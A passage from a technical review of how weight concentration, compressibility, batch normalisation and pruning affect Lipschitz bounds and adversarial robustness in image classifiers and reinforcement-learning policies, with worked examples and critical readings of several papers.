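A = max_D ‖√Σ′ V′ᵀ D U √Σ‖₂ / √(σ₁′σ₁) + R.

As before, the diagonal matrix D marks which hidden units are on, and the maximum runs over all on–off patterns. The square roots split each layer's singular values between its two neighbours, so that the full product counts each layer once. For the two networks above, with k = 2, A is 1 when the strong directions match and 0.35 when they are orthogonal. This lowers the bound for the orthogonal network from 16 to 5.7, which is still well above the true constant of 2.

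The remainder R allows for the weaker directions outside the top k:

R = √(σₖ₊₁/σ₁) + √(σ′ₖ₊₁/σ₁′) + √(σₖ₊₁σ′ₖ₊₁/(σ₁σ₁′)).

The remainder R is zero if both layers have rank k or less, but otherwise it shrinks slowly. R is still 0.21 when the largest discarded singular value in each layer is 1% of the top one. The paper describes A as never exceeding 1, but the formula can give a value above 1 when R is nonzero and the strong directions already match. In that case, the plain product of norms is the better bound.

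A layer of 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ on–off patterns, too many to check. Barsbey and colleagues therefore use a search method from SeqLip, an earlier bound by Scaman and Virmaux based on the same idea of alignment. In layers small enough for an exact answer, the search came within 1% of it. On the ten-layer network, SeqLip lowered the bound from 19,248, the product of norms, to 2,463, which is still more than 100 times the true constant of about 17. On AlexNet, an early image classifier, it lowered the bound from about 36 million to 5.5 million. Misalignment between neighbouring layers therefore accounts for only part of the gap between the product of norms and the true constant.

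### From the layers to the loss

Call the part of the network before its last layer the encoder. Multiplying the bounds for its layers and the alignment factors for its neighbouring pairs gives an upper bound on the encoder's l2 Lipschitz constant:

L = ∏ [(1 − ε)/(1 − β) · √h/k · ‖W‖_F] × ∏ A.

The first product runs over the hidden layers, each with its own Frobenius norm, and the second runs over pairs of adjacent hidden layers. The l-infinity version uses the row bound instead. Its alignment factor cannot split a layer between two neighbours, so each layer can belong to only one pair. With four hidden layers, for example, the bound can use the alignment of layers 1 and 2 and of layers 3 and 4, or of layers 2 and 3 alone. The method uses the pairing that gives the lowest bound.

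A corollary turns L into a statement about attacks on a two-class network. Such a network needs only one score s = cᵀz, where z is the encoder's output and c holds the last layer's weights. If the class label y is 1 or −1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)). An l2 perturbation of length at most δ moves z by at most δL, which changes the score by at most δL‖c‖₂. The loss never changes faster than the score does, since its slope lies between −1 and 1. Averaging over all inputs gives

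average loss under attack ≤ average clean loss + δL‖c‖₂.

The adversarial robustness gap is the difference between the two average losses, and by the corollary it is at most δL‖c‖₂. For l-infinity attacks, L is the row-based bound, and the sum of the absolute values of c's entries replaces ‖c‖₂.

The gap measures loss instead of accuracy, so it depends on the scale of the scores, and two networks can have the same robust accuracy but different gaps.

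A cap on the loss still limits the error rate. Every misclassified input has a logistic loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so the share of inputs misclassified under attack is at most the average attacked loss divided by 0.69. For example, a network with a clean loss of 0.05 and a gap of 0.05 misclassifies at most about 14% of its inputs under attack. If the bound puts that gap at 0.5, ten times its true value, it guarantees only an error rate below about 80%.

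### The test on binary MNIST

To match the corollary, Barsbey and colleagues split MNIST into two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 300 ReLU units and used low-rank factorisation to give the hidden layers different ranks. For each network, they chose k, computed ε and β from the trained weights, and compared the resulting bound with the measured robustness gap.

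If k exceeds the rank of a factorised layer, the k-th singular value is zero, β is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The researchers treat this as a sign that k should be lower. If the k-th singular value is only close to zero, the formula is still valid, but the bound can be extremely large, as in the example with ten singular values.

Across the networks, the correlation between the bound and the robustness gap was 0.947. The bound was about ten times too large, so it is much better for ranking these networks than for predicting how much an attack will raise their loss.

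A Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, including meaningless ones, so a network could have a large constant and still be stable around real digits. To check this, the researchers attacked 1,000 test images and divided the change in each image's encoder output by the length of the perturbation. The largest ratio is a lower bound on the encoder's true Lipschitz constant, and the average describes sensitivity around typical digits. Both rose and fell with the global bound across the networks, so the bound also tracks sensitivity near ordinary images.

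Barsbey and colleagues also separated the layers' contribution to the bound from that of the alignment between them. The product of spectral norms rose with compressibility, as expected, but interlayer alignment showed no consistent trend, so the layers' norms explain the rise in the bound in this test. If alignment had fallen steadily as the ranks fell, it might have cancelled the effect. The theory does not predict whether alignment should rise or fall, and they leave the question to future research.

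### How much the correlation shows

A bound this loose might easily have ranked the networks wrongly, especially since training can change the weights' scale, the alignment and the last layer. A wrong ranking would have counted against the theory, but the high correlation shows that none of these changes affected the ranking much within this family.

The correlation of 0.947 is much weaker evidence for the particular formula. The networks were designed to differ only in rank, and any two quantities that change steadily with rank are likely to correlate. For example, when a layer of rank k has equal nonzero singular values, its upper bound scales as 1/k and its true norm as 1/√k. Over the ranks 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 300, these two have a correlation of 0.98 with each other. A correlation of 0.947 with the gap cannot distinguish between them, and 1/k alone might have predicted the gap about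 as well as the full bound.

Lower rank also limits what a network can compute, which could make it more fragile for reasons unrelated to singular values. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes a control for this, comparing adversarial attacks with 15 ordinary corruptions, such as blur, noise and weather effects, in image classifiers with a narrow internal layer (a bottleneck). As the bottleneck ratio fell from 1.0 to 0.2, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with accuracy on clean images. Accuracy under adversarial attack was low at every width, including the widest. A general loss of capacity would not explain why the two kinds of robustness behaved differently.

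The same control would suit the MNIST networks. Concentration raises a layer's worst-case stretch but not its root-mean-square stretch of random noise, so lowering the rank should reduce accuracy more under attack than under random noise of the same length. If it reduces accuracy equally under both, reduced capacity would be the more likely explanation.

Another experiment in the same setting tests the formula more directly, because it checks a prediction that differs between the two norms. The row bound falls when each row has fewer large weights, while the spectral bound has no term for this. Barsbey and colleagues took networks that were already being trained to be compressible and added a penalty on the absolute size of individual weights, which favours unstructured sparsity. The penalty restored some of the robustness lost to neuron compressibility, but gave no such benefit under spectral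 compressibility. It also tends to shrink the weights, which could improve robustness by itself. But shrinkage alone would probably have helped in both cases, so the difference favours the bound's explanation. The paper also tests the theory with training methods, derived from the spread and alignment terms, that change those quantities directly.

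## Image classifiers trained to rely on few neurons or filters

The binary MNIST networks differed in the rank of their layers. Engineers who want a faster network often remove whole neurons or filters rather than reduce rank. Barsbey and colleagues tested whether concentration in a few rows has the same effect. They used colour photographs and trained a fully connected network and three convolutional networks, which slide their filters across the image. They trained each network from scratch and attacked it before removing any neurons or filters.

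### Penalising the lengths of rows

Group lasso adds the following term to the training loss for each layer:

α(‖w₁‖₂ + ‖w₂‖₂ + … + ‖wₕ‖₂).

Here the w's are the layer's rows and α sets the strength of the penalty. The term pulls every row towards zero with the same force α, however short the row is. A row that helps to classify images stays nonzero, because removing it would raise the rest of the loss by more than it would lower the penalty. A row that contributes little shrinks to zero. Ordinary weight decay penalises squared lengths, so its pull weakens as a row gets shorter and it rarely eliminates a row.

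Like the nuclear norm penalty, the group lasso penalty falls when all the weights shrink together. In the fully connected network, Barsbey and colleagues dealt with this by holding each layer's Frobenius norm fixed, as in the first MNIST experiment.

For the convolutional networks, the researchers kept ordinary weight decay and changed the penalty. The scale-invariant version of the penalty divides the sum of the row lengths by the layer's Frobenius norm. The table compares the two penalties for a layer with four rows.

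| Row lengths | Group lasso (α = 1) | Frobenius norm | Scale-invariant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 3.2 | 2 | 1.6 |

Halving every row halves the group lasso penalty but leaves the scale-invariant one unchanged. Concentrating the weight lowers both.

The scale-invariant penalty also makes long rows longer. Let S be the sum of the row lengths and N the Frobenius norm. The derivative of S/N with respect to the length n of one row is

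(1/N)(1 − nS/N²),

which is positive for rows shorter than N²/S and negative for longer ones. In the last line of the table, N²/S is 1.25, so the penalty lengthens the row of length 1.8 and shortens the other three. It therefore raises the largest row at the expense of the rest, which is the change that should make a layer more sensitive according to the row bound.

### Results on four architectures

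The fully connected network has four hidden layers of 2,000 ReLU units and no bias terms. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer convolutional network with skip connections, which add the input of a group of layers to its output. VGG16 is an older 16-layer design without skip connections. WideResNet-101-2 is a much deeper relative of ResNet-18 with extra filters in its inner layers. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

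| Network | Images | Robust accuracy as row concentration grows |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Falls |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Rises slightly, then falls |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | Falls, with no initial rise |
| WideResNet-101-2 | SVHN | Rises slightly, then falls |

These results come from l-infinity AutoPGD attacks on networks trained without adversarial training, with the perturbation limit reduced to 2/255. A larger limit could have hidden the differences. For example, a vision transformer that Barsbey and colleagues trained this way on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 11.1% at 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255.

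A strong penalty can also lower accuracy on clean images. Since an image that a network misclassifies without an attack cannot count towards its robust accuracy, the researchers also report the ratio of robust accuracy to clean accuracy. If one network classifies 90% of clean images correctly and 45% under attack, and another 80% and 40%, the second has lower robust accuracy, but the ratio is 0.5 for both because the attack succeeds on half of the images that each network gets right. In the experiments, the ratio fell along with robust accuracy, so the loss of clean accuracy does not account for the loss of robustness.

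The network might have become more fragile because concentration increased the effect of a perturbation, as the theory predicts, or because the penalty left smaller margins on images that the network still classified correctly. Either change would lower the ratio, so the ratio cannot distinguish between them. The one-layer MNIST experiment came closer to doing so because it measured how much each attack changed the hidden representation.

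The initial rise is harder to explain. Smaller weights, one of the competing effects described earlier, could explain the rise that Barsbey and colleagues found in ResNet-18 under ordinary group lasso. But they also saw a slight rise in ResNet-18 and WideResNet under the scale-invariant penalty, which does not directly reward smaller weights. They suggest that the penalty affects training in several ways, and that the balance between these effects depends on the setting. For instance, a mild penalty might remove filters that respond mostly to noise. Both networks with a rise have skip connections and VGG16 does not, but the image sets also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

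The fully connected network supports the theory most clearly because it consists only of weight matrices and ReLU activations, as the bound assumes, and its hidden layers have fixed Frobenius norms. The same pattern appears in the convolutional networks, which are more realistic designs but whose weight norms measure sensitivity less reliably.

### Other attacks

A single attack method could give a misleading comparison. For example, if the unpenalised networks' scores were so large that the gradients rounded to zero, those networks would look more robust than they are.

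Barsbey and colleagues therefore repeated the ResNet-18 experiment on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, AutoCG, Square Attack and the full AutoAttack. AutoCG is a relative of AutoPGD that combines each new gradient with the direction of the previous step. All four attacks gave the same qualitative result. Square Attack is the most useful of these checks because it does not use gradients.

Row concentration also made the fully connected network and ResNet-18 more vulnerable to l2 attacks, although the row bound concerns l-infinity perturbations. A plausible explanation is that a matrix with few strong rows also has few large singular values, as the random-matrix experiment suggested.

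### Adversarial training

Developers who care about robustness would normally use adversarial training, which might counteract the effect of the penalty. Barsbey and colleagues first tried using it to repair networks that were already trained. They took two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one without a penalty and one with a strong row penalty of 0.05, and fine-tuned both for 10 epochs (passes through the training data), varying the share of attacked images from none to all.

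Each share of attacked images gives one combination of standard and robust accuracy. Adjusting the share greatly shifted the balance between the two in both networks, but it did not remove the disadvantage of the network with concentrated rows, whose best available combinations were worse than the other network's.

Ten epochs may be too few to reorganise a trained network. In a second experiment, the researchers used adversarial training from the start, with attacked images making up half of each batch. To stay close to normal practice, they gradually lowered the learning rate to zero over 60 epochs and added randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images. They then attacked the networks at the full attack size of 8/255.

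Adversarial training made all the networks more robust, but greater row concentration still lowered robust accuracy in almost the same pattern as before. The row penalty was active throughout, so it competed with the adversarial objective. The experiment shows that standard adversarial training does not cancel the penalty's effect, but it does not settle whether a network with concentrated rows could be as robust as an ordinary one if, for instance, training also controlled the largest row or the alignment between layers.

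### Concentration within a row

Group lasso determines how many rows are strong but not how the weights are distributed within each row. This distribution affects vulnerability to l-infinity attacks, which can change every input by the full amount. Consider a first-layer neuron that reads all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image and whose weights have an l2 length of 1. If all the weights are equally large, their absolute values add up to √3,072, or about 55. If only 100 are nonzero and equally large, the sum is 10, and an l-infinity attack of a given size can change the neuron's weighted sum by less than a fifth as much. The largest change from an l2 attack is the same in both cases because it depends only on the row's l2 length.

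This fits the earlier result that an l1 penalty, which penalizes individual weights, offset some of the robustness loss from row concentration but not the loss from spectral concentration. In that experiment, Barsbey and colleagues also trained networks with only the l1 penalty for comparison.

Sparse rows do not remove the danger, however. An attacker who knows which 100 inputs a neuron reads can still change all of them.

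### Concentration from a higher learning rate

A network can become concentrated even without a penalty that encourages it. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change during training, also affects the kind of network that results. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with progressively higher initial learning rates and measured their row compressibility and robustness to l-infinity attacks.

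Raising the learning rate improved robustness at first, but the improvement quickly disappeared once the rate was high enough to increase row compressibility. This makes it less likely that group lasso itself caused the earlier results, for example through a conflict between its penalty and the classification task.

The evidence is still indirect, since the learning rate affects much more than the rows. A very high rate could make a network fragile for other reasons and also concentrate its rows. The main evidence for a connection is that robustness began to decline where compressibility started to rise. Developers may therefore want to measure concentration after ordinary training too, because a learning rate chosen for convenience may already have made a network easy to attack as well as easy to prune.

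### Separating concentration from scale

The Lipschitz bound multiplies a term for each layer's structure by the layer's Frobenius norm. Doubling either one doubles the bound, so either could explain a loss of ordinary robustness. Barsbey and colleagues found a way to distinguish them with a prediction about universal perturbations, each of which causes errors on many different images.

Adding a perturbation a to an image changes the first layer's output before ReLU by Wa, which is the same for every image. If a few neurons dominate the layer, an attacker can choose a perturbation that strongly changes one of them, which will affect a large part of the representation for any image.

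Suppose a first layer has 2,000 rows of length 1, and the weights in each row are equal in size but have a different pattern of signs. An attacker who can change each input value by at most 2/255 can shift one neuron's value by 0.43 by matching the signs of its row. If the layer instead has 20 rows of length 10, its Frobenius norm is the same, but the matching perturbation shifts one neuron by 4.3. The neuron's response to the clean image also grows tenfold, so the shift is no larger relative to that response. The attacker gains because the neuron is now one of 20 active values instead of one of 2,000, so the shift affects a larger share of the whole representation.

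Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant gives the attacker no such advantage, because Wa and Wx grow by the same factor. Barsbey and colleagues therefore predicted that greater concentration, but not larger weights, would create universal perturbations.

They tested this on two series of fully connected networks. In one, they increased the row penalty and kept each layer's Frobenius norm fixed. In the other, they used no row penalty and fixed the norm at increasingly large values. They attacked both series with ordinary perturbations, computed separately for each image, and with universal ones found by a method based on FGSM.

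| Change to the network | Ordinary attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Frobenius norm | More vulnerable | No added vulnerability |
| Greater row concentration | More vulnerable | More vulnerable |

Both changes made the networks easier to attack one image at a time, but only one helped universal attacks, so general fragility cannot explain the difference. The result fits the idea that concentration creates sensitive directions that many images share.

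In a ReLU network without offsets, doubling the weights of all four hidden layers multiplies every score by 16 but changes no decision, even on attacked images. A larger norm must therefore harm ordinary robustness through its effect on training. One likely reason is that large scores make the training loss small too soon. In a two-class network, a training image with a margin of 0.5 has a logistic loss of 0.47, which is large enough for training to keep moving the decision boundary away from the image. If larger weights raise that margin to 8, the loss falls to about 0.0003 and the image has almost no further effect on the boundary, although it is no further from it. The last layer could shrink to compensate, but it doesn't have to. This would leave many images close to a boundary without giving them a common direction of attack.

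The researchers repeated the comparison with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18's layers have very different widths, so the researchers fixed each layer's norm at a multiple of its starting value instead of using one value for all layers. The results followed the same pattern.

They also reversed the experiment by training ResNet-18 networks against universal perturbations. If universal attacks depend on a few dominant filters, defending against them should make those filters less dominant. For comparison, they trained other networks against ordinary perturbations. Finding a universal perturbation at every training step takes a lot of computation, so they used the one-step FGSM method for both kinds and generated the attacks from a tenth of each batch.

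Training against universal perturbations led to a much lower β, the spread in size among the strongest filters, than training against ordinary ones. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the defence did not penalise spread directly. It also suggests that a developer might reduce spread without giving up compressibility, since β measures how much the strong filters differ, not how many there are.

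### Why batch normalisation complicates the argument

ResNet-18 and WideResNet normally use batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each filter. Let w be a filter written as a row of weights, and let μ and s be the mean and standard deviation of its output w·x. The step replaces w·x with

γ(w·x − μ)/s + b,

where training sets the scale γ and the offset b. During training, μ and s come from the current batch of images. Afterwards, the network normally uses fixed values that it stored during training.

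If a filter w becomes ten times longer, the mean μ and standard deviation s of its output become ten times larger and the normalised result stays the same. The length of a filter therefore has no direct effect on what the network computes. Batch normalisation can make the outputs of two filters equally large even if their lengths are 10 and 0.1. Conversely, if two filters have the same length and the same γ, but their outputs have standard deviations of 2 and 0.02, batch normalisation amplifies the second filter's output 100 times more than the first's.

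Implementations add a small constant, commonly 0.00001, to s² to avoid division by zero. This value limits the amplification factor to about 316 times γ, so filters with weights close to zero still fade from the output. A penalty strong enough to push filters to zero therefore still makes the network rely on fewer filters. But filters that differ only moderately in length may have the same influence.

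This makes some of the ResNet-18 results harder to interpret. Smaller weights probably do not explain the initial rise under group lasso, because batch normalisation cancels a uniform shrinkage of the filters before it. Similarly, fixing a layer's Frobenius norm at a higher value does not make the normalised layer more sensitive. It can still affect training, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a long row less than that of a short one, so training may reach a different solution. The experiment with the fully connected network avoids this problem.

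After training, μ and s are fixed, so each filter acts like a row γw/s. The row-sum and spectral norms of the matrix made from these rows again describe how much the layer can amplify a perturbation. Measuring compressibility on these rescaled rows would test the theory more directly than measuring it on the raw weights.

### Exponential growth with modest weights

When the network computes μ and s from the batch it is processing, even the rescaled rows are not enough to bound its Lipschitz constant, because changing an input also changes the rescaling. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that the Lipschitz constant of such a network can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1.

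The proof treats a whole batch as one input, a matrix X with a row for each example and a column for each feature. Each layer multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, and then rescales every column to length 1. In a network without normalisation, the product of the spectral norms would limit the Lipschitz constant to 1. The proof constructs two batches on which the network exceeds this limit.

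1. The first batch, X, has columns that are nearly parallel. Its smallest singular value, √ε, is therefore tiny but not zero.
2. The second batch, Y, is the same except that its smallest singular value is exactly zero. The distance between the two batches is √ε.
3. With suitably chosen orthogonal matrices, each layer makes the singular values of X more equal by at least a fixed factor, until they are all reasonably large. If the network has m layers, ε can therefore be exponentially small in m.
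4. Rotating the rows and rescaling the columns cannot raise the rank of Y, so at least one of its singular values stays zero. The final distance between the two batches is at least the smallest singular value of X, which is now above a constant that does not depend on the depth.

The ratio of the final distance to √ε grows exponentially with m. Soleymani and colleagues also add a linear classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the two outputs. The clean batch then has a margin that does not shrink with depth, but an exponentially small perturbation changes the decision. They extend the result to batch normalisation that subtracts the mean and to ReLU networks. For ReLU networks, they add an offset that keeps all the values positive so that ReLU leaves them unchanged.

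The instability arises because the data is concentrated and normalisation amplifies its weakest direction. Unlike in the case that Barsbey and colleagues describe, the weight matrices are not concentrated, since all the singular values of an orthogonal matrix equal 1. Therefore, neither a low product of weight norms nor an even distribution of weights guarantees that a network with batch normalisation is robust.

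But the theorem describes the worst case, with specially chosen weights and batches. In a test with two features, the distance between the constructed batches grew exponentially with depth, while the median and 95th percentile distances for random nearby pairs barely changed. The theorem also assumes that μ and s are recomputed from the perturbed batch. A deployed classifier with stored values of μ and s does not recompute them, so its sensitivity depends on the fixed rescaled rows.

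### Noise that leaves the image's own patterns

A photograph, treated as a matrix of pixel values, usually has a few large singular values and many small ones. Soleymani and colleagues used the proof to predict that noise that adds new singular directions to a real image would do more damage than noise that only changes the sizes of its existing singular values.

They tested this on a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 and on small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. All the networks used batch normalisation. They compared four kinds of noise: independent noise in each pixel, noise shared along rows, noise shared along columns, and changes to the singular values alone. All four had equal total energy before the pixels were clipped to their valid range. Changing only the singular values reduced accuracy, confidence and margins much less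 than the other kinds of noise did.

However, the rank of the noisy image does not fully explain the results. Independent pixel noise strongly increased the measures of rank, but row and column noise often left them unchanged or lowered them. Row and column noise still did much more damage than changing the singular values. It may matter more whether noise moves an image in directions in which training images rarely vary. Filters that respond to such directions have a small s, so batch normalisation amplifies their outputs. This explanation would also work with stored values of μ and s, whereas the theorem requires values computed from the perturbed batch.

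A comparison with similar networks that lack batch normalisation gives some support to this view. On MNIST, the normalised networks often kept high accuracy under weak noise but lost it abruptly once the noise passed a moderate level. The networks without normalisation lost accuracy more gradually. The experiment used random noise, so it does not show how the two designs compare under an adversarial attack, which would search for the most damaging direction.

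## Pruning networks that are already trained

Concentrated weights can make a network fragile even before it is pruned. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) proves that setting single weights to zero never worsens a certain guarantee of robustness, an upper bound on the network's sensitivity. This does not contradict the experiments of Barsbey and colleagues, which mostly compare unpruned networks and control for the overall size of their weights. The theorem also assumes that the surviving weights keep their values, so it does not cover retraining after pruning.

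### A guarantee that pruning cannot worsen

Pedley and colleagues study reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy learns by trial and error to control something, such as a simulated robot. At each step, the policy reads the robot's state, chooses an action and receives a reward. An attacker can alter the readings within a size limit ε, but the robot still moves from its true state. The value of a state is the total reward that the policy can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The theorem limits how much value the best possible attack can take away:

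largest loss of value ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε.

The constant α depends on the rewards and on how much later ones count, and c depends on how randomly the policy acts. Only L̃ depends on the weights. For a ReLU network it is

L̃ = ∏ min{‖W‖_F, √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖_∞)},

where the product runs over the layers, ‖W‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute weights in one column and ‖W‖_∞ is the row-sum norm. The proof has five steps.

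1. By an earlier result on this kind of attack, the loss of value is at most α times the largest change that the attacker can cause in the policy's action probabilities.
2. That change is at most c times the change in the network's output.
3. The output changes by at most ε times the product of the layers' spectral norms.
4. A spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, nor the square root of the largest column sum times the largest row sum. Replacing each spectral norm with the smaller of these two gives L̃.
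5. Both replacements depend only on the absolute sizes of the weights, so neither can rise when a weight becomes zero.

The resulting bound is very loose. The experiments discount rewards by 1% per step, which makes α 19,802 times the largest possible reward per step, but no attack can change a value by more than 200 times that reward. The policies vary their actions with a standard deviation of 0.1, so c is about 4. For a perturbation of length 0.075, the bound is therefore tighter than the 200-times limit only if L̃ is below 0.034. The middle layer of each policy network is a 256-by-256 matrix, initialized as a scaled orthogonal matrix. A random orthogonal matrix of that size has a spectral norm of 1 but contributes a factor of about 14 to L̃. For these policies, the theorem almost certainly gives no guarantee beyond the 200-times limit, before or after pruning.

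Pedley and colleagues also derive a tighter bound from the network's sensitivity around each state. Pruning can raise that one.

### Three simulated robots

The experiments used three standard simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Pedley and colleagues pruned gradually, starting a quarter of the way through training rather than with finished policies, so training could enlarge the remaining weights. They acknowledge that robustness therefore need not rise steadily, even though each deletion lowers L̃.

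They measured the reward that policies earned under four kinds of attack. They report up to 25% higher certified robustness at 95% or more of the clean performance, but reward under these attacks does not certify robustness. The baseline was an unpruned policy that they had trained to keep its action probabilities stable under perturbations. The table shows the best setting for magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. They defined "best" as the highest average of clean and attacked reward, each relative to the baseline.

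| Robot | Weights removed | Clean reward | Average reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |

The Hopper result fits the idea that pruning reduces sensitivity, since only the attacked reward improved. The Walker2d result doesn't fit, because the clean reward rose by more than the attacked reward, so the amount of reward lost to attacks must have grown by at least 24%. Results also varied between training runs. In Walker2d, the worst runs with magnitude pruning averaged only 53% of the baseline's reward under attack.

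Deleting weights at random produced average gains of 33% to 37% under attack, at least as large as those from magnitude pruning, although it reduced the clean reward in HalfCheetah by 10%. The gains may therefore come more from having fewer weights, or from the effect of pruning on training, than from the choice of which weights to remove.

The gains disappeared at high sparsity. In Hopper, robustness rose until about 40% of the weights had been pruned, after which the policy got worse at the task. HalfCheetah kept its clean performance up to about 70% sparsity. Pedley and colleagues describe Walker2d as collapsing past 50%, which is hard to reconcile with their best setting of 70%.

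They explain the decline with a second bound, which limits how far an attacked, pruned policy can fall short of a chosen comparison policy. It adds up three terms:

- the unpruned policy's shortfall without an attack;
- the performance lost by changing the weights, which grows with the length of the vector of deleted weights;
- the robustness term α · c · L̃ · ε, computed for the pruned network.

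Pruning lowers the last term and tends to raise the second-to-last. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, which keeps the vector of deleted weights short. This is one reason to expect it to do little damage at first.

### Deletion can raise a norm

The theorem requires L̃ because removing a single weight can increase the spectral norm. Whether pruning can increase a norm depends on what it removes.

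| Deleted | Spectral norm | Row-sum norm |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rows | Cannot rise | Cannot rise |
| Smallest singular values | Stays the same | Can rise |
| Single weights | Can rise | Cannot rise |

Deleting rows only removes some of a layer's outputs, so no input can produce a longer output than before. Truncation keeps the largest singular value, so the spectral norm stays the same. But it changes every weight, which can increase the row-sum norm, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For example, the 3-by-3 matrix with 0.9 on the diagonal and −0.1 everywhere else has singular values 1, 1 and 0.7 and a row-sum norm of 1.1. Dropping the smallest singular value leaves 0.67 on the diagonal and −0.33 elsewhere, which raises the row-sum norm to 1.33. A layer can thus become more sensitive to l-infinity perturbations while its l2 sensitivity stays the same.

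A 2-by-2 matrix is enough to show the effect of deleting one weight.

| Rows | Spectral norm | Factor in L̃ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1.414 | 2 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 1.618 | 1.732 |

The true worst-case stretch rises by 14%, while the factor in L̃ falls by 13%. The stretch rises because the deleted weight had been cancelling part of another weight's effect. The pruned layer stretches the input (0.85, 0.53) most, producing outputs of 1.38 and 0.85. In the original layer, the second output for this input was only 0.85 − 0.53 = 0.32.

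Neurons can cancel each other too, so even removing a whole neuron can make a network more sensitive. For example, if two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x) and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always zero. Removing the subtracted neuron changes the output to ReLU(x) and raises the Lipschitz constant from 0 to 1, even though the norms of both layers fall.

Pruning can also reduce the margin. In the earlier two-class example, the score difference is 3x₁ + 4x₂. At the input (1, 1), the margin is 7, the l2 Lipschitz constant is 5 and the safe radius is 1.4. Deleting the weight 3 lowers the constant to 4, but it also lowers the margin to 4, so the radius shrinks to 1. At the input (−0.5, 1), the same deletion raises the margin from 2.5 to 4 and doubles the radius from 0.5 to 1. A lower Lipschitz constant therefore does not determine whether pruning makes the classifier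 safer on a given image. A classifier with all its weights deleted has a constant of zero but cannot distinguish any classes.

Retraining brings back the problem that Barsbey and colleagues describe. In the earlier example of a layer with 300 equal singular values, truncation to rank 10 does no harm by itself. It leaves the spectral norm at 0.058 and lowers the Frobenius norm from 1 to 0.18. If training then restores the Frobenius norm without raising the rank, the growth is limited to ten directions, so the spectral norm must rise to at least 0.316.

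### Verified accuracy of pruned image classifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within a size limit changes a classifier's prediction. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds within the time allowed. Li, Chen and colleagues found in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022) that pruning can raise verified accuracy considerably.

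Part of the reason resembles step 5 of the proof above. A simple verifier tracks an interval for every neuron. If the inputs to a layer can change by up to the amounts in a vector r, the outputs can change by at most |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Deleting some weights and leaving the others unchanged can only narrow these intervals.

Narrower intervals also make ReLUs easier to verify. If a neuron's interval lies entirely on one side of zero, its ReLU acts as a linear function. If the interval contains zero, the neuron is called unstable, and the verifier must approximate the ReLU or consider both cases. The number of cases can double with every unstable neuron, so the verifier often runs out of time. The share of unstable neurons generally fell as Li and colleagues removed more weights.

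They tested a seven-layer convolutional network with l-infinity perturbations of up to 2/255. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for Network Slimming, a structured method that removes whole channels (filter outputs, along with all the weights attached to them). Certified training minimises a worst-case loss computed from the verifier's bounds.

| Training | Channels left | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
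|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial | 35% | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% |
| Certified | 100% | 54.1% | not reported | 43.0% |
| Certified | 79% | 59.2% | not reported | 47.5% |

Across all the pruning methods, verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 12.5 to 24.5 percentage points with adversarial training and by 1.6 to 8.2 points with certified training.

The large gains under adversarial training do not show that the pruned networks were more robust. The true robust accuracy lies between the verified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, which is between about 1.5% and 68.6% for the unpruned network and between about 26.0% and 49.6% for the pruned one. Pruning made the network much easier to verify, but it lowered clean accuracy by 25.5 points and accuracy under attack by 19. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and expressiveness,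 since a network with only stable neurons would be a linear function.

Under certified training, pruning raised both clean and verified accuracy. The verifier succeeded on about 80% of the correctly classified images before pruning (43.0 of 54.1 percentage points) and after it (47.5 of 59.2), so nearly all of the gain came from better classification. The gain is real but probably smaller than the table suggests, because Li and colleagues verified the networks from every round of pruning on the same 200 images and reported the best one, which favours networks that did well by chance. At a perturbation size of 8/255, Network Slimming raised verified accuracy only from 29.3% to 29.8%.

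After each round of pruning, the researchers also reset the surviving weights to their starting values and trained the network again. The narrower intervals therefore reflect the retraining as well as the pruning.

Pruning a neuron makes it stable by fixing its output at zero. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, treat pruning as a special case of replacing a ReLU with a straight line, where training can adjust the line's slope and offset. After this replacement, the verifier needs no approximation for the neuron, but the neuron can still pass on information. Han and Kim choose to replace unstable neurons with wide intervals and large outgoing weights, because these loosen the bound most, whereas pruning methods usually target the neurons that matter least to accuracy.

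### Removing filters from a robust ResNet-18

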